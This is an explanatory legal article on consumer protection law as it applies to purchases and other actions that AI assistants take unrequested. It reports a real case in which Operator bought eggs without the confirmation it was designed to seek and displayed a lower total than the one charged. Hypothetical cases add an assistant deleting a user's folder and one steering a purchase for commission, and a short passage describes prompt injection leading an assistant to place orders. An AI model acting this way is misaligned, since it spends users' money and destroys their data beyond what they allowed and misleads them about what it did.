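# Consumer protection law applied to unrequested actions by AI assistants

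## What counts as an unrequested action, and which rules could reach it

Consumer protection law governs how businesses may deal with private individuals, including what they must tell a buyer before a sale, which selling methods are banned, and when a buyer may cancel and get a refund. Legislators wrote most of it on the assumption that a person looks at an offer, decides, and places the order. Some people now have an AI assistant place the order. An AI assistant is software that can operate other services to carry out a user's tasks, as well as answer in text. It can fill a basket and pay for it, start a subscription, send an email or change files, and sometimes it does more than the user asked. The user may then face a bill or a loss that no person chose. Whether consumer law helps, and against whom, depends on exactly what the assistant did.

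### Assistants and unrequested actions

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer and competition law in the UK, says in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that AI assistants differ from chatbots because they run with some independence from continuous human supervision, pursue an outcome over several steps, and may operate across different companies' systems. They may also decide for themselves when to go ahead and when to ask the user for confirmation. The industry calls this software an "agent", but lawyers already use that word for a person with the power to make contracts for somebody else. They disagree about whether software can be an agent in that sense, so "assistant" is the safer term.

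An unrequested action is something an assistant does that the user did not ask for and that the task did not require. A user who asks for a restaurant table doesn't spell out that the assistant should open the booking site, enter a date and type in a phone number, but those steps count as requested because the task requires them. Buying a paid membership of the booking site would be unrequested unless there were no other way to get a table, and even then most people would expect the assistant to ask first.

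A badly executed request is one of the mishaps that resemble unrequested actions. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), the technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking Operator, an early OpenAI assistant that worked a web browser by itself, to look for a cheaper internet plan. Operator reported one at $13 a month, but the page actually showed minus $13, the saving against the existing plan. Because Operator was carrying out Fowler's request, though badly, a customer who relied on the figure would have a complaint about the quality of the service rather than about an unrequested act.

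A user may also have permitted an action only in general terms. *Google Buy for Me Lets Gemini Auto-Purchase* (Chen, 2026) describes Google's "Buy for Me" feature, which completes a purchase automatically once a product meets the user's price and brand conditions. Someone who sets a ceiling of $80, forgets about it and is charged $79 did ask for the purchase, but a charge of $95 would be unrequested. Vague permissions are harder to interpret. An instruction to "keep the fridge stocked" covers milk, but it is unclear whether it covers champagne.

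Finally, a third party can induce the action by planting instructions in a web page or an email. The assistant processes them as if they came from the user and places an order. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The user did not ask for that order either, but there is a wrongdoer outside the relationship between user and provider (the company that offers the assistant to the consumer), so the rules on fraud and unauthorised payments become relevant. In practice, however, a card statement looks the same whether the assistant erred or an attacker steered it.

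### How far assistants act alone, and how far people want them to

In March 2026 *Agentic AI and consumers* described the agents British consumers were using as limited to customer service software and early shopping assistants that search, compare and start simple actions once the user confirms. OpenAI went further on 13 November 2026, when it launched ChatGPT Wallet, a payment tool for its personal assistants, which it calls dots. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, but the Wallet is open at first only to Pro subscribers in the United States. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan.

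That approval step may not last in its present form. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to hand over purchases entirely, within spending limits, product categories or time periods they approve beforehand. Google's feature already works on this kind of general permission. As general permissions become more common, more disputes will be about what the permission covered.

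Consumer surveys on this subject in 2026 have produced mixed results. Signicat, a Norwegian company that sells digital identity checks, found that 65% of Europeans welcome AI help with tasks such as finding information and filling in forms, while 69% are uncomfortable letting AI make purchases for them. *Consumers not ready for AI to make purchases on their behalf* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 19% would trust AI with a small purchase and 8% with a large one. According to the Taiwanese news report *歐洲最新調查：近七成消費者拒絕AI代客結帳* (商傳媒, 2026), the respondents were 4,050 adults in nine countries who had all applied for a financial product in the past year. They are therefore not quite a cross-section of Europe.

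Many Americans use AI assistants but hesitate to trust them with money. In a survey of 2,026 US adults by the fraud-prevention firm SEON, 68% said they use an AI agent at least weekly for a personal task, but half were uncomfortable with one using their card even for a purchase they had requested (Bacudo, 2026, *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk*). This discomfort was more common among Boomers (65%) than Millennials (34%). In Visa's *2026 global digital shopping index agentic edition* (2026), 56% of shoppers were willing to let an agent search and compare, but fewer than four in ten were willing to give it their saved payment details.

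MediaPost's *Study* (2026), however, reports a finding by the marketing agency Croud that 69% of Americans are open to AI purchasing on their behalf. The two 69% figures conflict less than they seem to, because a person can be open to an idea but uncomfortable with it today, and Visa also found most consumers willing to let agents buy given the right guardrails. Each result also suits the business of the firm that published it. The most relevant figure for unrequested actions is the share of people who would not require approval at all, which was only one in ten in an Accenture survey from June, according to Hale's *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent more* (2026).

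### Five test cases

The same five cases serve to test every rule. Case A happened. The other four are hypothetical.

| Case | What the user asks for | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | Find the cheapest dozen eggs for delivery | The assistant buys a dozen eggs for $31.43 |
| B | Convert a file | The assistant opens a free trial, which becomes a subscription at €20 a month |
| C | Nothing | The provider adds an assistant to the user's existing subscription and raises the price from €10 to €13 at renewal |
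| D | Draft a letter to a landlord | The assistant sends the letter and deletes a folder |
| E | Buy a named pair of shoes at €60 | The assistant buys a €75 pair from a merchant that pays the provider commission |

Case A comes from the same columnist's test of Operator. The AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, dates it to 7 February 2025. Fowler asked Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have ..." and gave a home address. Operator needed logins for grocery delivery services to run the search, and Fowler supplied them without thinking about the credit cards saved in those accounts. It first found eggs at $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator switched to Instacart, another delivery service, and Fowler walked away from the computer. A few minutes later, Fowler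 received a purchase alert from the card company's app.

The eggs cost $13.19. Delivery added $7.99, service fees $4, a priority fee and a tip $3 each, and a bag 25 cents, for a total of $31.43. Operator displayed a total of $19.68. It did not ask for confirmation, although OpenAI had designed it to do so before any purchase or other significant step. OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. Without that admission, the case would rest on one journalist's reconstruction. The agent mode that OpenAI later built into ChatGPT also asks permission before making a purchase or sending an email, and OpenAI has trained it to refuse bank transfers, according to AARP, the American association for older people.

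Two details complicate the case. Fowler had allowed Operator to put eggs in a basket on a different site to see their price, so a lawyer for the other side could argue about how far that permission went, though on any natural reading it didn't extend to buying them. Operator also failed to find cheap eggs, so a consumer might have separate complaints about the search and the unrequested purchase.

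ChatGPT Wallet requires the user's approval before a payment, which should be more reliable than depending on the software to stop and ask. But Operator paid with a card that the shop already had on file. An assistant logged in to such an account can pay without using the Wallet, so the Wallet's approval check wouldn't apply.

In Case B, unlike the case of the eggs, the user pays nothing on the day the assistant acts and may notice nothing. The €20 charges start later and repeat. Free software converts most common file types, so the task did not require a subscription.

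In case C, the provider charges the consumer for an assistant that nobody requested. The assistant itself does nothing, so the case strictly falls outside the definition of an unrequested action. It belongs with the others because the consumer's complaint is very similar, and because the charge results from a company's own decision.

Nobody sells anything in case D, so there is no price to refund. The harm may still be serious, since the letter may damage relations between landlord and tenant and the folder may have held the only copies of family photographs. Sending the letter is at least related to what the user asked for, while deleting the folder is not.

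Case E is close to bad execution, since the user wanted to buy shoes but did not request this pair at this price. *Agentic AI and consumers* separates the risk that an agent is not a "faithful servant", because its design steers the user towards someone else's profit, from the risk that a faithful one errs. A €15 overspend costs the consumer the same whether it results from a mistake or a commission, but the law may treat the two very differently. The case does not describe the Wallet as it stands, because OpenAI initially takes no cut of purchases, as *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (Owen, 2026) notes, though such purchases could become a source of revenue later.

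### The parties and their contracts

Up to four parties are involved: the consumer, the provider, the merchant (the business the assistant buys from, if that is not the provider) and a payment firm. The consumer has a contract with the provider, usually a subscription or a set of terms accepted at sign-up. The consumer's contract with the bank or card company that issued the card determines what happens when a payment goes wrong. If the assistant's order is valid, the consumer also has a contract of sale with the merchant. The merchant accepts cards under its own agreement with a payment firm.

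ChatGPT Wallet shows how a provider can stay out of the sale. The card network issues a token, a substitute card number, so neither the assistant nor the merchant handles the real one. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), users deal directly with the merchant, which controls pricing, delivery, returns and customer service, and they keep their card's existing protections for eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item.

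The provider and the merchant may have a commission agreement, as in case E, or no agreement at all. Some merchants don't want to deal with assistants. Steele writes that Amazon moved almost at once to block Meta's assistant Muse from shopping on its site, and that United Airlines announced its own restrictions in November 2026. An assistant that gets through anyway may place an order that the merchant's terms forbid, which gives the merchant an argument to use if the consumer later complains.

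Cases A, B and E involve all four parties. In case C the provider is also the seller. Case D involves only the consumer and the provider, with the landlord as a bystander. These arrangements cause much of the difficulty. A buyer's most familiar rights, to cancel, return and be repaid, are rights against the merchant. In case A the merchant only filled an order from a logged-in customer with a saved card, and the company whose software went wrong is not a party to the sale.

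### What consumer law is for, and who enforces it

Ordinary contract law treats the two sides of a bargain as equals and holds them to what they agreed. But a private buyer usually knows less than the business and cannot bargain over its standard terms, so consumer law puts duties on traders (the EU and UK term for anyone who deals with consumers as a business) and gives consumers rights that a contract cannot take away. Two law professors, Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher, argue in The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* that the American rules on false advertising, disclosure and trademarks all presume that somewhere in the transaction "a person is deliberating". That may not be true when software does the shopping. The argument is strong for rules that work by informing people, but weaker for rules about refunds or unordered goods, which protect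 consumers even if they have read nothing.

EU consumer law consists of regulations and directives. A regulation applies directly in every member state, so consumers across the EU can rely on the same text. A directive requires member states to achieve a result through their own national laws. Someone with a claim under the Consumer Rights Directive (2011/83/EU), which covers pre-sale information, order buttons, cancellation and unsolicited goods, sues under the national law that implements it and normally cannot invoke the directive itself against a private company. The same applies to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005/29/EC), the EU's general law on unfair business conduct towards consumers. The Digital Services Act, which covers online intermediaries, platforms and search engines, and the AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems according to their risk, are regulations. The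 Digital Fairness Act, a set of consumer protection rules that the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would also be a regulation but is not yet law. The UK kept most of the rules it had made from EU directives when it left the Union, and has since rewritten some of them in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024.

In the EU, national authorities do most of the enforcement, and they coordinate when a company breaks the rules in several countries. The European Commission supervises the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act. In the UK, the CMA shares enforcement with local trading standards officers. Since April 2025 it has been able to decide that a company has broken consumer law and fine it without going to court first. The CMA says businesses are responsible for how they treat consumers, whether they use people or AI systems to deal with them. In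 the United States, the Federal Trade Commission acts against unfair or deceptive practices, and state attorneys general enforce their own states' consumer statutes. These authorities do not exist mainly to recover small sums for individuals, so a consumer who wants $31.43 back turns to the merchant, the card company or a small claims court.

### Which rules could reach the five cases

"Unrequested action" has no fixed legal meaning, so a consumer has to show that the facts meet the conditions of a specific rule. Unsolicited supply means goods or services that reach a consumer who did not order them, and the rules on it are the natural ones to consider first for the eggs and for the added assistant in case C. The right of withdrawal lets an EU consumer cancel most distance contracts within 14 days without giving a reason. It looks useful for the trial in case B and the shoes in case E, provided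 the consumer finds out in time.

Other rules govern how a business behaves, and forbid unfair commercial practices, meaning conduct towards consumers that is misleading, aggressive or contrary to professional diligence. Cases C and E are more likely to qualify, because the provider made the change itself in C and earns money from the substitution in E. If the trial page in Case B buried the monthly price, it may have used a dark pattern, which is an interface design that deceives or manipulates people into choices they would not otherwise make. That label fits awkwardly, though, because the page would have misled software rather than a person. Case D fits worst because it involves no seller or sale.

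The legal position on the purchases depends largely on attribution, which means treating the software's act as the legal act of a particular person. If the order for the eggs was legally Fowler's own, Fowler owed the $31.43 unless there was a way out of the contract. Otherwise, there was no contract.

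## Whether the consumer is bound by an order the assistant placed

In case A, Fowler never pressed the order button, but chose to use Operator, logged it in to an account with a saved card, and walked away. Under most legal systems, that would probably be enough to make the order Fowler's. The consumer then needs a rule that undoes the contract, and several of the possible rules depend on what the merchant knew.

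### Software as a tool

A legal agent owes duties to the principal, the person for whom the agent makes contracts, and can also be liable to outsiders. If a personal shopper claims a permission that the customer never gave, the merchant can recover its loss from the shopper. Software owns no property and cannot be sued, so nobody can recover anything from it. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), a summary of case law that US judges often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The user of a malfunctioning program is in the same position as the user of any other faulty instrument, even if nobody foresaw the fault.

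Treating the assistant as a tool, like a fax machine, is harder on the user than treating it as a human agent, because the user cannot argue that a tool lacked authority. When a human agent goes beyond instructions, the principal may not be bound.

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute, and every US state except New York has enacted a version of it. It uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that starts or answers a transaction without a person reviewing each step. The drafters explain in their official comments that an electronic agent is a tool, despite the name, and that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results.

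Section 9 attributes an electronic order to a person if it was "the act of the person", which the drafters take to include the acts of that person's electronic agent. Their example is a company computer that sends a purchase order when stock levels meet conditions the company has set. Under Section 9, the effect of the order depends on the circumstances and any agreement between the parties. A court could therefore find that the order for the eggs was Fowler's and still have to decide what effect it has.

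Section 14 rules out the objection that nobody meant to make this particular contract. Two programs can form a contract between the people who use them, even if no individual knew about it or saw the terms. In the drafters' view, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. On its face, section 14 covers case A, where Operator placed an order and Instacart's system accepted it.

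The reasoning works less well for Operator than for the stock computer. A company that sets a reorder level intends to buy when stock falls that far, but Fowler asked for a search, and it is a stretch to infer an intention to buy from that. The drafters partly foresaw this difficulty when they wrote that software might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly. Davis Wright Tremaine, an American law firm, reported in its briefing *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) that courts had not yet applied the common-law rules on agency to autonomous AI systems.

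### The American rule on errors

Section 10 of the Act lets an individual avoid some mistaken orders. Suppose a shopper types 11 instead of 1, and the website processes the order without offering a chance to check it. The shopper can avoid the order by promptly telling the seller about the error and following reasonable instructions for returning the goods. Anyone who has already used the goods or benefited from them loses this right. The seller cannot exclude the rule in its terms, but it can prevent the rule from applying by adding a confirmation page.

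Fowler would fail the first condition, which requires an error "made by the individual in dealing with the electronic agent of another ...". Fowler typed nothing wrong, and the program that made the mistake was on Fowler's side of the sale. The drafters' comments limit the rule to human error and call a mistake by the electronic agent a "system error", which falls under the general law of mistake unless the parties had agreed on a security procedure that would have caught it. FindLaw's January 2026 text of California's version still has the 1999 wording.

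A lawyer for Fowler might reply that Operator was OpenAI's program, so Fowler was dealing with another person's electronic agent. The argument isn't absurd, since OpenAI built and ran the software. But the drafters were writing about the other party to the sale, and the remedy makes sense only against that party, because the buyer must notify it and return the goods. Fowler would also need to point to a personal error in the order. Leaving Operator logged in and unattended was perhaps imprudent, but it is hard to describe that as an error in ordering the eggs.

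The section would be more useful if the shop supplied the assistant. The drafters had in mind customers dealing with the seller's software, as when someone asks a supermarket's own assistant for "twelve eggs" and accidentally confirms twelve cartons.

### Mistake and authority

American courts normally release a buyer from a contract because of the buyer's own mistake only if certain conditions are met. The mistake must concern a basic assumption of the contract and make the deal materially worse for the buyer, and the buyer must not have borne the risk of it. Also, either the seller must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. A court would not find it unconscionable to charge $31.43 for a dozen eggs. Fowler would therefore have to show that Instacart had reason to know of the mistake, but Instacart had received an ordinary-looking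 order from a logged-in customer. A court might also find that someone who gives a new and experimental assistant access to a grocery account takes the risk of what it buys.

It is unclear whose knowledge counts when the merchant's side is automated as well. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The majority looked at the programmer's state of mind when writing the program, found no knowledge of anybody's mistake, and treated the trades as valid. Under that approach, Fowler would have to prove what the engineers who built Instacart's checkout had in mind in case A, which seems hopeless.

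German law is more generous to the consumer. A person who did not mean to declare what they declared can avoid the contract without proving that the other side knew of the mistake, but must compensate the other side for relying on the declaration. In 2005 the Federal Court of Justice allowed a retailer to avoid the sale of a laptop that was advertised at €245 instead of €2,650 because of a software fault. A consumer could cite that case, although the software there changed a price that a person had chosen, whereas Operator made the purchase without being asked. The compensation might also use up most of what the consumer gains by avoiding the contract, since a grocer that has delivered eggs it can't resell has lost nearly the whole price.

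Some lawyers apply the rules on human agents to assistants anyway, which at first seems better for the consumer. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, says a contract binds only if the AI agent acts within actual or apparent authority. Actual authority may be express or implied. In Davis Wright Tremaine's examples, an instruction to buy two Bon Jovi tickets for a certain show at up to $400 each gives express authority, while an instruction to place the regular grocery order every Sunday implies some discretion about how to do it. Fowler gave Operator neither kind of authority to buy, and the user in case E set a price of €60, which the assistant ignored.

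But the merchant could recover most of this through apparent authority, which arises when the principal's own conduct leads an outsider reasonably to believe that the agent has permission. Handing over a login with a saved card seems to be such conduct. The doctrine fits a little awkwardly, because Instacart thought it was dealing with Fowler, not with an authorised agent. A court would probably reach the same result through the ordinary contract test of how a reasonable person in the merchant's position would have understood the order.

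Under agency law, a principal (here, the consumer) who learns of an unauthorised purchase and keeps the goods may ratify it. A consumer who eats eggs that an assistant bought without permission may therefore lose the argument that the order was not binding.

### Unexpected actions under the UNCITRAL Model Law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model statutes that countries can enact as their own law. It adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. In its official guide to the Model Law, UNCITRAL (2025) keeps to the tool theory and describes automated systems as having no will or legal personality of their own.

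Article 7 attributes an automated action according to the procedure the parties have agreed on or, if there is none, to the person who "uses the system for that purpose". The guide's relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, and who benefited. Some of these point to OpenAI, which controlled far more of Operator's behaviour than Fowler did. But the drafters had in mind people who use systems that other companies run, and they did not attribute actions to those companies by default. Fowler could object that the purpose was searching, not buying. Article 7(3) weakens that objection, because a surprising outcome is not by itself a ground for denying attribution.

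The provision that deals most directly with case A is Article 8. It is optional, and it applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise. It stops the other party from relying on an automated action if two conditions are met:

- The party to whom the law attributes the action "could not reasonably have expected" it.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

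If both are met, the merchant cannot rely on the order, and a court may find that there was never a contract.

Fowler should satisfy the first condition. The test is objective, and the guide allows a court to consider what information the user had about the system. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before any purchase. The guide also records a view from the drafting that an action is unexpected if the party, had it known, would not have made the contract or would have done so only on fundamentally different terms. Instacart's best reply, though a weak one, would be that Fowler had let Operator fill a basket on another site.

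The second condition is hard to meet because the grocer would have seen a request for one carton of eggs, with a valid card and a tip. The $31.43 total may be excessive for a dozen eggs, but people who use delivery apps often pay a lot for convenience, and the fees were the merchant's own standard charges. A sensible grocer would have called to check an order for 400 cartons, but would have had no reason to question this one.

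The result could also change if the merchant received the user's instructions along with the order. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Google's Agent Payments Protocol provides a way to record and prove what a user authorised. If such a record read "search only", or "up to €60" in case E, a merchant that accepted the order anyway would find it hard to claim it did not know about the restriction. A merchant that pays for referrals, as in case E, may also learn what the customer originally asked for. Article 8 may therefore protect consumers better as assistants pass on more information, although this would give merchants a reason to prefer not to receive it.

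Merchants could also try to shift the risk to consumers by contract. Pinsent Masons advises retailers to cover authority, ratification and liability for purchases by AI agents in their standard terms. Such terms must pass legal fairness tests to bind a consumer, so a retailer can't put every risk on the customer.

The Model Law was written mainly for trade. UNCITRAL based Article 8 on the premise that a party who uses automation in its "trade-related activities" bears the risk of what the system produces. That premise is reasonable for a wholesaler with a legal department, but less reasonable for an individual consumer. The Model Law also covers consumer sales, but national consumer protection law takes priority where the two conflict.

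### The European Law Institute's alternative

The European Law Institute, an independent organisation of lawyers and scholars that proposes legislation, wrote its rules for consumers from the start. According to the institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025), its fellows adopted the rules on 15 April 2025. The rules are a proposal without legal force. They separate the consumer's contract with the assistant's supplier from the contract the assistant helps to make with a business.

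Article 22 limits attribution to the consumer if the assistant deviates from reasonable expectations. European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) describes this as a safeguard against malfunction or overreach and does not mention a second condition about what the merchant knew. On that reading, Fowler would not owe the $31.43. A consumer in case E would also have a strong argument, since no one expects an assistant to treat €60 as €75. The rules would also require suppliers to let consumers confirm or object to what the assistant proposes. The Commission's own proposal also addresses this kind of setting.

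At the same event Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised the concern that the outcome could be unfair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. A grocer that did nothing wrong would have delivered eggs but have no contract under which to charge for them. Tang also doubted that the rules really treat assistants as tools, because some of their features look like agency law. That seems right about Article 22, under which software is judged much as a court judges a human agent, by whether it stayed within what the user could have wanted.

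The objection about fairness is serious, but requiring the supplier to reimburse the merchant may answer it, because the merchant would then lose little from Article 22. The participants discussed insurance and whether suppliers are best placed to avoid these risks. OpenAI could have made Operator's confirmation step more reliable, and neither Fowler nor the grocer could. Tang warned, however, that some of the liability rules might discourage innovation by burdening suppliers too heavily, and Dirk Staudenmayer, a head of unit in the European Commission's justice department, also worried about overly rigid obligations.

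### Who acknowledges the duty to pay

European consumer law contains several protections that apply whatever the merchant knew. Some of them assume that a person is sitting at a screen.

Under Article 8(2) of the Consumer Rights Directive, an online trader must show the main terms, including the price, directly before the consumer orders. It must also ensure that the consumer "explicitly acknowledges" that the order implies an obligation to pay. If ordering involves a button, the label must be "order with obligation to pay" or something equally unambiguous. Otherwise the consumer is not bound. In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), a dispute over a hotel booking made through a "complete booking" button, the EU's Court of Justice held that only the words on the button count, not the text around it.

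Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, considers it unclear whether an assistant that presses a correctly labelled button can make the acknowledgement for the consumer, or whether a human has to confirm separately. Christoph Busch is a law professor at Osnabrück and was one of the four scholars who led the work on the European Law Institute's rules.

There are arguments for and against counting the assistant's click as the consumer's acknowledgement. If the law treats the assistant's order as the consumer's, it would be odd to treat the click that placed it as somebody else's. The trader has also done everything it can, and can't see who is pressing the button. On the other hand, the button's label exists to make a person stop and think before spending money, and it doesn't serve that purpose when software does the clicking.

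However, if the law insisted on a human click, the consumer would not be bound by any order an assistant placed alone, including orders the consumer had clearly requested. Someone who set an $80 limit and was charged $79 could change their mind and refuse to pay, and the merchant could not have protected itself. A court that foresaw this would probably prefer to let the software acknowledge, at least for purchases within the user's instructions. The argument for requiring the human is much stronger when a purchase falls outside those instructions, as in case A.

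The UK has equivalent rules in its Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013. *AI shopping agents*, a briefing by the law firm CMS, points out that these rules bind the merchant, and not directly the company that supplies the assistant. CMS suggests that the rules arguably make no sense if a consumer gives only general criteria, such as a blue T-shirt in XL for £30 to £40 from any shop, and leaves the rest to the software. It compares this with letting a relative or personal assistant buy something online with the consumer's card. That person sees the information and presses the button, and few people would say that the shop had broken the law. CMS thinks that giving the required information to the AI agent might likewise be acceptable.

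The button rule is most useful if the merchant has broken it, because then it doesn't matter who clicked. In case B the assistant may have pressed a button labelled something like "Start free trial". In *Conny* (2024) the Court of Justice applied the rule to a contract that required the consumer to pay only if a further condition was met. By the same logic, a trial that turns into a €20 subscription unless the user cancels probably needs a button that mentions payment. If the converter site had no such button, the user would not owe the €20, whether or not software can acknowledge an obligation to pay.

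Some assistants place orders without a button, by exchanging structured messages with the shop's computers through an application programming interface (API). Busch argues that this makes compliance with rules about screens structurally impossible. That is true of the label but perhaps less so of the acknowledgement, because Article 8(2) requires a label only if ordering involves "a button or a similar function". A merchant could ask the assistant for its user's confirmation before accepting an order.

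### Correcting errors before the order

Article 11 of the E-Commerce Directive, the EU's basic law on online business from 2000, resembles section 10 of the American Act. It requires traders to give consumers effective technical means to identify and correct input errors before placing an order. Most shops comply with a basket page and a summary. The directive leaves the penalty to national law. In the UK, which kept its version of the rule, a customer who was not given these means can cancel the contract unless a court orders otherwise.

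This rule would not help Fowler much. If the shop showed a summary page, it provided a way to correct errors, but nobody used it. Fowler also did not enter anything wrongly. The rule could matter if an assistant misinterprets a request and orders the wrong quantity, and the shop's interface for software has no review step. Even then, Article 11 does not apply to contracts concluded entirely by email or "equivalent individual communications", and a trader might argue that an exchange between its server and one customer's assistant is such a communication. That argument looks weak if the server gives every assistant the same automated replies.

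### The right of withdrawal

European buyers have a better remedy for many unwanted purchases in the 14-day right of withdrawal, which applies whether the consumer or the assistant placed the order. The period runs from delivery for goods and from the conclusion of the contract for services. If the trader failed to inform the consumer about the right, the period is up to 12 months longer.

The shoes in case E are the easy example. The consumer tells the merchant within 14 days of delivery that they are withdrawing from the purchase, sends the shoes back, and receives the €75 and the cost of standard delivery. The consumer usually pays the return postage, and the merchant can deduct money if the shoes have been worn outdoors. The consumer therefore has a small loss, but does not have to raise the commission or prove that the assistant had no permission to spend the extra €15.

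Even if case A had happened in Europe, the consumer might not have been able to return the eggs, because the right of withdrawal does not cover goods "liable to deteriorate or expire rapidly". Milk and fresh fish clearly fall under this exception. Eggs have a best-before date of up to 28 days after laying, so a consumer could argue that they do not expire rapidly. But a grocer would reply that it can't responsibly resell eggs that have spent several days in somebody's kitchen, and most courts would probably sympathise.

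The eggs cost only $13.19 of the $31.43, so the treatment of the fees matters more. A trader who has to refund a purchase must normally refund standard delivery too, but need not refund the extra cost of a more expensive delivery option that the consumer "expressly" chose, so the $3 priority fee would be in dispute. If the delivery platform sells its service under a separate contract, the consumer can lose the right to withdraw from that contract once the delivery is complete, but only if they expressly agreed to an immediate start and acknowledged that they would lose the right. In both cases a court would again have to decide whether software can expressly choose or agree to something for a person who knows nothing about it.

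The exceptions exclude quite a lot of what people might want an assistant to buy:

| Unrequested order | Can an EU consumer withdraw? |
|---|---|
| Shoes | Yes, within 14 days of delivery |
| Eggs | Probably not |
| File converter subscription | Yes, normally within 14 days of the start of the trial |
| Film for immediate download | Not after supply has begun with the buyer's express consent and acknowledgement |
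| Hotel room for a fixed date | No |
| Flight | No |

Travel is the largest gap in consumers' ability to get a refund. Booking a trip is a standard demonstration of an AI assistant, and a mistaken flight can cost a hundred times as much as a mistaken order of eggs. CMS expects that in most cases UK consumers will be able to return an item an assistant bought by mistake and get a refund, which is reasonable for clothes and electrical goods but too optimistic in general.

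In case B, the user may discover the subscription too late to withdraw. The Court of Justice held in *Sofatutor* (2023) that a consumer who takes a free trial that becomes a paid subscription has only one right of withdrawal, which runs from the start of the trial. If the trial lasts a month, the right has normally expired before the first €20 charge appears on a statement. But if the trader did not clearly inform the consumer, when the contract was made, that payment would follow the free period, the consumer gets a new right to withdraw when the paid period begins. If the assistant signed up without reporting back, the user was informed only if telling the software counts as telling the user.

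Since June 2026, online traders have also had to provide a withdrawal function on their websites, typically a button. Busch raises the idea of adding a "withdrawal API" alongside it, so that an assistant could cancel through the same channel it used to order. That would be convenient, but an assistant that can place unrequested orders could presumably also cancel orders without being asked.

American consumers have no general equivalent for online purchases. The Federal Trade Commission's three-day cooling-off rule covers sales at the buyer's home and at temporary locations such as hotel rooms and fairs. Someone in Fowler's position must rely on the shop's returns policy or dispute the card payment.

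### Whether the rules need changing

Busch argues that EU consumer law mainly protects consumers around the moment of purchase, but the user of an autonomous assistant decides earlier, when setting it up and choosing its limits. Busch also finds that existing EU consumer law offers little specific guidance on how to divide the risk of an unexpected purchase between the consumer, the provider and the trader.

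Busch proposes fairly modest changes. The Commission would first publish guidance on how existing directives apply to assistants, while new legislation would settle the most urgent points, including the validity of contracts made through AI agents and the meaning of "explicit acknowledgement". Later, once it was clear which technical standards had won out, legislators could build the duties to inform and obtain consent into the protocols that assistants and shops use to communicate. Busch would also distinguish assistants that ask before each purchase from those that buy alone within set limits, and require stronger design safeguards for the second group. The paper appeared in July 2026, four months before the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the project behind it, but the views are Busch's own.

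The opposing view is that existing contract law can already handle these orders. When UNCITRAL's members negotiated the Model Law, they felt that a separate rule on unexpected actions was unnecessary and might do harm by interfering with basic concepts of national law. They kept Article 8 only as an option for countries that want to supplement their existing rules. The American Act of 1999 likewise left the law of mistake unchanged. Special rules for assistants would also mean that the law governing a purchase depended on whether a person or a program placed the order, which would lead to disputes about which of them did.

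A European court is very unlikely to hold a contract that both sides want invalid merely because software made it. But in case A, contract law will usually require the consumer to pay, because an order that looks normal gives the merchant no reason to suspect a mistake, and almost every unrequested purchase looks normal to the merchant. In Europe, the consumer's main protection is then the right of withdrawal, which works well for goods such as shoes.

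The comparison with a human helper also leaves out how the consumer would recover the money. A person who sends a cousin shopping has usually known the cousin for years, and can ask for the money back if the cousin buys the wrong thing. With an assistant, the consumer would have to claim against the provider. The Model Law does not affect any such claim, but it does not create one either. CMS warns that a provider in the UK cannot rely on a blanket exclusion of liability, since the rules on unfair terms would make it unenforceable. But the consumer would still have to prove that the provider broke a duty, and few people would go to that trouble over $31.43.

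If a court decided that the order was not the consumer's, the rules on unsolicited supply might let the consumer keep the eggs without paying.

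## Rules on unsolicited goods and services

Inertia selling means sending people goods they did not order and billing anyone who keeps them. Returning the goods takes time and postage, and many people pay because they assume they have to. Legislators in Europe and North America responded by letting recipients keep the goods and ignore the invoice. Someone whose AI assistant buys eggs without being asked is in a similar position, except that the grocer did receive an order.

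### How silence stopped counting as consent

According to *Unsolicited Goods* (Rüfner, 2012), an entry in an encyclopedia of European private law, most German jurists of the early 19th century seem to have thought that anyone who did not return unordered goods had to pay for them. They relied on a maxim of church law that whoever stays silent appears to consent. By the end of the century, courts in Germany, France and England had rejected that idea. In the English case, *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), an uncle offered to buy his nephew's horse and wrote that he would consider it his if he heard nothing back. The court held that the nephew's silence did not count as acceptance.

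Recipients could now safely stay silent, but until late in the 20th century most European legal systems treated a recipient who started using the goods as having bought them. The English Parliament legislated against inertia selling in 1971, following several American states, and in 1997 an EU directive on distance selling required every member state to do so. Rüfner observes that such laws tend to make the supplier's position "as uncomfortable as possible". Most of them also stop the supplier from demanding the goods back. They are deliberately harsh because they were aimed at suppliers who had chosen to send the goods.

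### The two steps in EU law

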